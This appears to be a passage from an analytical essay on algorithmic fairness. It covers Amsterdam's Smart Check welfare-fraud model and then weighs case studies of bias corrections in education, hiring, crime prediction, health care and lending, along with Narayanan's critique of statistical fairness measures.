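Reweighting alone cannot explain the pilot's results, because the same reweighted model had passed its test before the pilot. It probably contributed to the result for nationality, because the correction had brought that gap close to zero and even a modest change in the applicants or the labels could then reverse it. The change for gender was larger, since the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often before the pilot and women more often during it.

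A threshold that was too low is a good explanation for the rise in investigations. Suppose 55% of the training cases but only 5% of live applications were worth investigating, and that applications worth investigating, and those that weren't, otherwise looked the same as in training. A score of 0.56, calibrated on the training data, would then correspond to a real chance of about 5% that a live application was worth investigating. To flag only people for whom that chance was at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.97.

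Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but its effect on their accuracy depends on how well the model ranked live applicants, which totals at a single threshold cannot show.

However, the lower base rate does not explain why the bias changed direction. In the example where both groups have a false positive share of 15%, the false positive rates are 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. If the base rate fell to 5% in both groups and these rates stayed the same, the false positive shares would rise to 27% and 35%. Non-Dutch applicants would then be worse off, the opposite of the pilot's result.

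Something else must therefore have changed between the test and the pilot, possibly the applicants. The test used applications from 2021 and early 2022, while the pilot covered a few months in 2023. If more of the Dutch applicants or women who had nothing to investigate happened to have features that raised their scores, the same model would have wrongly flagged more of them.

Another possible explanation is the labels, because investigators decide whether a flag was wrong and may have judged cases differently once their conclusions affected people's benefits. In the pilot, wrong flags fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, as they had with caseworkers. This could mean investigators were more likely to find a problem in the files of men and foreigners, whoever had flagged them. But both directions would match by chance one time in four, and this theory doesn't explain why the original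 model showed the opposite pattern.

Chance could also account for part of the reversal. If the 1,600 applicants included equal numbers of men and women, a 22% difference would exceed the 95% margin of error only if the model had wrongly flagged more than about 18% of men. Several gaps changed direction together, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same applications.

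The available data can test only some of these explanations. The city provided totals for the model before and after reweighting, and for three sets of records: the training and test data, the first test and the pilot. Comparing both versions on the same records isolates the effect of reweighting, which very probably caused the worse result for parents. Comparing the reweighted model's results across the sets shows that something changed in the pilot, but not whether it was the applicants or the labelling. To find out, investigators would have to judge a mixed sample of old and new applications without knowing which period each came from or whether the model had flagged it. The sample would also need to include unflagged applications, to find the cases the model missed.

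The city also could not fully reproduce its own work. It was unable to recreate the original split between training and test records, so a rerun may test the model partly on cases it learned from. Its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding, although Lighthouse Reports found them substantively the same. The near-doubling of wrong flags for non-Western applicants is too large for these problems to matter much. The near-equality after reweighting is less certain, because a small discrepancy could change which group came out worse.

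### Whether the city was right to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project still wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Groot Wassink later told the council he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot of an algorithm that contained "enormous bias".

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city had required itself to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No pilot could have done that, and one with 1,600 applications left a lot of room for doubt. A limit on the acceptable gap between groups, agreed in advance, would have given both sides a standard to test the model against.

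Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, described this as "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. The city had made no systematic attempt to correct the officials' bias.

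This is a strong objection to anyone who opposes the model only because it was biased. But it does not show that the model was better, and the pilot could not determine whether it was. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no comparison from the same months. But Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If the city kept decisions that these reviewers made independently of the model, they would be the best available basis for a comparison.

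Many critics objected to the project regardless of its error rates. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about it in autumn 2021. The council persuaded the city to drop features such as age, but in March 2022 it still called for the experiment to end, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

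Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the caseworkers' process was also discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lag behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents and officials' distrust of claimants. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare, feared that officials would use the system to hide "behind digital walls", which would make mistakes harder to correct. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but do not apply for it.

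Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, objected that after years of development, the council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. IJmker recalled talking with a colleague about using the money to hire more staff for personal contact with residents.

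### What the city has published since

The final evaluation went to a council committee in February 2024. After a technical session in March, the council accepted the alderman's decision on 17 April. Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

After the journalists published their findings in June 2025, a spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The spokesperson also blamed national welfare law, which obliges municipalities to punish people who break the rules. The city had promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by then had postponed it several times.

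The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still presents results from before the pilot, including more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations, as advantages of the model.

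## Failures in education, hiring, government data, health care and lending

Amsterdam corrected Smart Check, used it on real applicants and measured the result. The main cases in this section are tests on past records or simulations, so they did not change anyone's decision. They also differ in what selection means for the person.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Meaning of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario college | Test on real records | A prediction of success, so no adviser makes contact |
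| US job applications | Test on employers' real responses to invented applicants | A callback for an interview |
| Bristol crime rates | Test on real records | None, because the model predicts a rate for each area |
| Hospital outcomes | Test on real records | Depends on how the hospital uses the prediction |
| Loans | Simulation | A loan, which helps only borrowers who repay it |

### Education

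An early-warning system predicts which students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact the others. Colleges often buy these systems from suppliers that do not let them see or change the model. *Fairness Theatre* tests what a college can still achieve by adjusting the predictions. The researchers trained boosted trees on half of 168,550 records of first-semester students at one public college in Ontario. Treating the model as closed, they applied six adjustments to its predictions and measured the results on 42,138 held-out records.

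One adjustment, modification with bias scores, reverses predictions it identifies as biased until the groups' true positive rates differ by no more than a set limit, here 5 percentage points.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful students predicted to succeed (true positive rate) | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Struggling students passed over (false positive rate) | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |
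| All students flagged for an adviser | 12.2% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 8.6% |

The adjustment changed 4,842 predictions. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of these changes removed a struggling student from the advisers' list. The rest removed successful students who had been flagged unnecessarily. The list shrank from about 18% of students to 6%, which would have left roughly two-thirds of the advisers' places empty. A college that monitored only the gaps between women and men would have seen an improvement, because the gaps narrowed on all three measures.

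The gap between women and men was only 3.5 points before the adjustment, already within the limit. A third group probably triggered the adjustment: students whose gender the college had recorded as neither male nor female or had not recorded. Their true positive rate was 66.7%, but the test data included only 42 of them, about 18 of whom succeeded. If this group was the cause, the method changed thousands of predictions to correct a rate based on very few people.

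Two other adjustments treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. In the comparison by residency, the smallest group was international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often than domestic students (91.6% against 75.6%). One of these adjustments, bias mitigation post-processing, changed 706 predictions, all in favour of international students. The share of struggling international students who were overlooked rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

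The other was reject-option classification, which widened the gap in predicted success from 16 to 21 points, mostly by predicting failure for more domestic students. Students predicted to fail get help from an adviser, so some of them would have benefited. Judging by the rates, the college would have flagged about 450 more domestic students who were struggling and about 600 more who went on to succeed.

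The researchers reran both methods with the disadvantaged group defined as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success. Reject-option classification then narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but it missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the researchers' version could correct only a minority group.

A fourth adjustment brought every group's selection rate close to 50%. It would have flagged about half of all students, which is 100 per adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students. The remaining two adjustments changed few predictions.

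These results come from one college, and the researchers simulated the supplier's restrictions. They could not check whether their model's predictions matched those of the system the college uses. They also wrote their own versions of the six methods, so the group-size rule is a fault in their implementations but may not be in others. The college counts a transfer to another institution as a failure, and its records do not show which students had received help.

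### Hiring

Researchers use audit studies because ordinary hiring records do not show whom an unbiased employer would have called back. In an audit study, they send employers invented applications that are comparable except for one characteristic. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an audit of age discrimination that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security across 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

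The researchers trained classifiers to imitate these decisions, as a company might when automating its screening. Each classifier selected the top 16% of applicants. The standard correction, resampling, deleted older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate.

To test the result, they also repaired the employers' labels. They used a random forest to estimate each applicant's chance of a callback as a younger person and as an older one, with everything else unchanged, and used the difference to estimate how much age mattered. They then removed a callback from the younger applicant for whom age mattered most, gave one to an older applicant, and repeated this until the callback rates were equal. Equal rates were a reasonable target because the résumés were designed to be equally good.

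The table gives the results for a random forest. The gap is the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, so a positive number means the classifier favours younger applicants.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Employers' decisions | 3.8 points |
| Resampled | Employers' decisions | −3.1 points |
| Resampled | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

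Resampling seemed to have overcorrected in favour of older applicants when measured against the employers' decisions, but the results still favoured younger applicants when measured against the repaired labels. The gap on repaired labels was 9.5 points with a neural network. Repairing the training labels as well as resampling cut the random forest's gap by 60% and lowered its AUC by about a point. None of these classifiers was much use for screening, since even the uncorrected ones had an AUC below 0.6.

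The main finding, that biased test labels can hide discrimination, is convincing and agrees with Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. The size of the effect is less certain, because the reported difference of 7.3 points is larger than the published counts allow. By those counts, making the callback rates equal takes about 408 changes in each age group, which could move the gap by at most about 5.5 points even if the classifier had selected all of those applicants. The printed algorithm also gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age mattered least, which contradicts its stated purpose and may be a misprint.

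The proposed correction also has an advantage in this test because the same method repaired both the training labels and the labels used to judge the result. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the applicants' true quality.

The researchers also made the data more like ordinary records, in which groups differ in their qualifications. Employers preferred Spanish speakers, so they selected a sample in which 90% of younger applicants but only 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. After resampling, the neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the employers' labels and younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels. Some of those 27 points may not be discrimination, because the groups now differed in a skill employers wanted and the repair still aimed for equal callback rates. A company using its own applicants' records would have the same difficulty.

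### Government data

*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used public data from Bristol, England, to predict the number of crimes per 1,000 residents in each ward (a local voting area). The models were accurate overall, with an average error of about 3 to 5 crimes per 1,000, but the errors were larger in wards with a high proportion of ethnic minority residents. When the models predicted crime in 2022 from earlier years, the average error differed by 12 to 20 crimes per 1,000 between wards with high and low proportions of Chinese residents.

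The researchers tried four corrections: copying examples from the smaller group of wards, blending existing examples into new ones, adding random noise to copied examples, and reweighting. They counted a correction as effective if it narrowed the gap by more than 25%. Across four kinds of model, four ethnic or religious groups and two ways of dividing the data, only nine of 128 results met that standard. Some corrections made the gap much wider. Adding noise, for example, increased a neural network's gap for Chinese residents from 13 to 24 crimes per 1,000.

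Bo and colleagues blame the data and give several reasons:

- Conditions changed. Between 2016 and 2022, 58% of the features shifted significantly. The government changed the rules for free school meals in 2018, for example, and recorded crime fell during the Covid lockdowns.
- Figures on ethnicity and religion come from a census held every ten years, so they may be out of date.
- Other features act as proxies. In one test, removing ethnicity and religion from the inputs left the gap for Chinese residents almost unchanged, at 13.5 instead of 13.4.

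Changing conditions can explain only part of the failure. The corrections failed in 61 of 64 cases when the test data came from a later year, and still failed in 58 of 64 when the researchers mixed all the years before dividing the data, so that training and test records had similar conditions.

The choice of methods may matter more, because all four corrections changed or reweighted the training examples and none penalised the gap in errors directly. The researchers also measured absolute errors, which tend to be larger where there is more crime, so a model that was wrong by 10% everywhere would appear unfair to high-crime wards. This measure does not show whether the predictions were too high or too low, so it is unclear whether a police force using them would send these wards too many officers or too few. The study therefore shows that these corrections were unreliable on one city's data,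 but not that the data made fairness impossible.

### Health care

In a study described in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained models on three large sets of patient records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They then applied corrections based on several definitions of fairness and compared the results by age, ethnicity, gender and race.

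The corrections made error rates or score distributions more similar across groups, as intended. But the predictions became less reliable, and satisfying one definition of fairness meant violating another. "You might actually make the algorithm worse for everybody," Shah said. Stanford HAI's article gives no figures, so it does not show how much reliability fell or which patients would have been affected.

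Later work helps explain how such losses arise. Ionescu and colleagues' reweighted models, for example, missed more cases in the minority. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues found that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups. A correction that forces equal performance may therefore have to discard accurate predictions.

In a better-known failure, a health care provider offered extra care to patients with high predicted costs, and black patients had to be much sicker than white patients to qualify. The cost predictions were unbiased, but the provider had used future spending as a measure of medical need, so equalising the errors in predicted spending would not have solved the problem.

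Separate thresholds are sometimes a sensible way to correct miscalibrated scores, so that people with the same real risk receive the same treatment. Doctors use formulas called the pooled cohort equations to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and usually consider statins above 7.5%. The equations overestimate risk for East Asian patients, so doctors often apply a different threshold to them. If a score of 10% means a real risk of 7%, for example, the usual threshold would lead to treatment that the guideline does not recommend.

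### Lending

A loan is a benefit only if the borrower can repay it. In 2018 Liu and colleagues introduced the term "delayed impact" for what happens to people after a model's decision. In their example, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A borrower's expected change in credit score is positive only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a bank lends to 100 people who each have a 40% chance of repaying, about 40 will gain 75 points and about 60 will lose 150, an average loss of about 60 points.

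Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, simulated 100,000 applicants using the same 2003 credit scores as Hardt and colleagues. Black applicants made up 12% of the total, and about a third of them would have repaid. The researchers trained models with exponentiated gradient under five fairness criteria and compared each with an uncorrected model:

| Criterion | Effect on black applicants' credit scores |
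|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Worst result, with a fall on average |
| Equal opportunity | Worse than no correction |
| Equalized odds | Worse than no correction |
| Equal false positive rates | Worse than no correction |
| Equal overall error rates | About the same as no correction |

The corrections worked by the usual tests. Enforcing demographic parity cut a decision tree's gap in selection rates from 49 percentage points to less than half a point, and accuracy fell only from 88% to 85%. White applicants' average gain hardly changed.

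This is because an accurate model approves people who are more likely than not to repay. To close the gap, the corrected model had to approve some black applicants who were more likely to default. Even when black applicants made up 88% of the training data instead of 12%, the corrected models did about as well as the uncorrected one, but no better.

The result depends on the assumed gains and losses. If repaying adds 100 points and defaulting subtracts 100, only demographic parity lowers black applicants' average score, but three other criteria do worse than no correction. If repaying adds 150 and defaulting subtracts 75, the break-even chance of repayment falls to one in three and most differences shrink.

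The effect of a correction also depends on how cautious the lender was beforehand. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' study needed an 82% chance of repayment to make money. If it lowered the threshold for a disadvantaged group to 75%, even the riskiest new borrowers would gain about 19 credit score points on average. A moderate correction could therefore help a group that a larger one would harm.

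Jorgensen and colleagues assume that a refusal has no effect on an applicant, and they leave out whatever the loan paid for, such as a car needed to get to work. Their simulation is good evidence that equal selection rates can damage people's credit, but it doesn't show whether those people would have been better off without the loan.

### Whether statistical fairness matters

Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is a property of a whole system of decisions, including the institution and the people who work there. On this view, the algorithm's error rates alone are weak evidence of what happens to people.

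After judges in Kentucky began to receive risk scores for criminal defendants, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, while black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. The score was not more racially biased than the judges had been, and a test of its error rates could not have predicted the disparity.

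Narayanan also objects that a focus on gaps between groups leaves out other injustices. Even if COMPAS had made equal errors for black and white defendants, courts would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not committed. A hiring tool could likewise treat every group equally and still be useless. Suppliers of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score.

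In other cases, people mainly need a way to challenge a decision. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which officials had used an automated system to help accuse people of welfare fraud. A right of appeal requires paid staff, so organisations resist it more than they resist correcting a statistical gap.

In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but argues that the public should decide how much a company must do to make up for past segregation.

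Narayanan accepts that pressure over bias has changed some systems. Amazon abandoned a gender-biased résumé screener, and police in Durham, England, changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. Facebook changed how it delivers ads, although Narayanan qualifies this example by citing a 2025 outside evaluation. Narayanan does not measure who gained or lost from these changes.

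Narayanan wants researchers to study how to design the whole process instead of tuning models. That includes setting goals the public can understand, giving staff room for judgement and comparing costs that developers usually ignore. For example, a welfare office might do more good by spending part of its modelling budget on helping more people, even if it became slightly worse at identifying those in greatest need.

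Much of this is persuasive, but group error rates are still relevant. When a flag leads directly to an investigation, a false positive harms a person, so the false positive rate measures part of the outcome. Researchers found the problem in Kentucky by comparing results for black and white defendants. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias by applying the same kind of measure to them as to the model. Comparing harms and benefits also requires these figures to show which groups are harmed.

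Narayanan partly agrees. In a textbook with Barocas and Hardt, he treats fairness measures as diagnostics that can reveal discrimination in the wider system, but rejects using them as constraints. The Ontario and loan results support that caution, because in both cases a model met its constraint and left people worse off. However, those constraints required equality without limiting harm. A maximum error rate for every group, in line with Mittelstadt and colleagues' proposal, would limit harm directly, and a welfare office could adopt one while slower reforms were under way.
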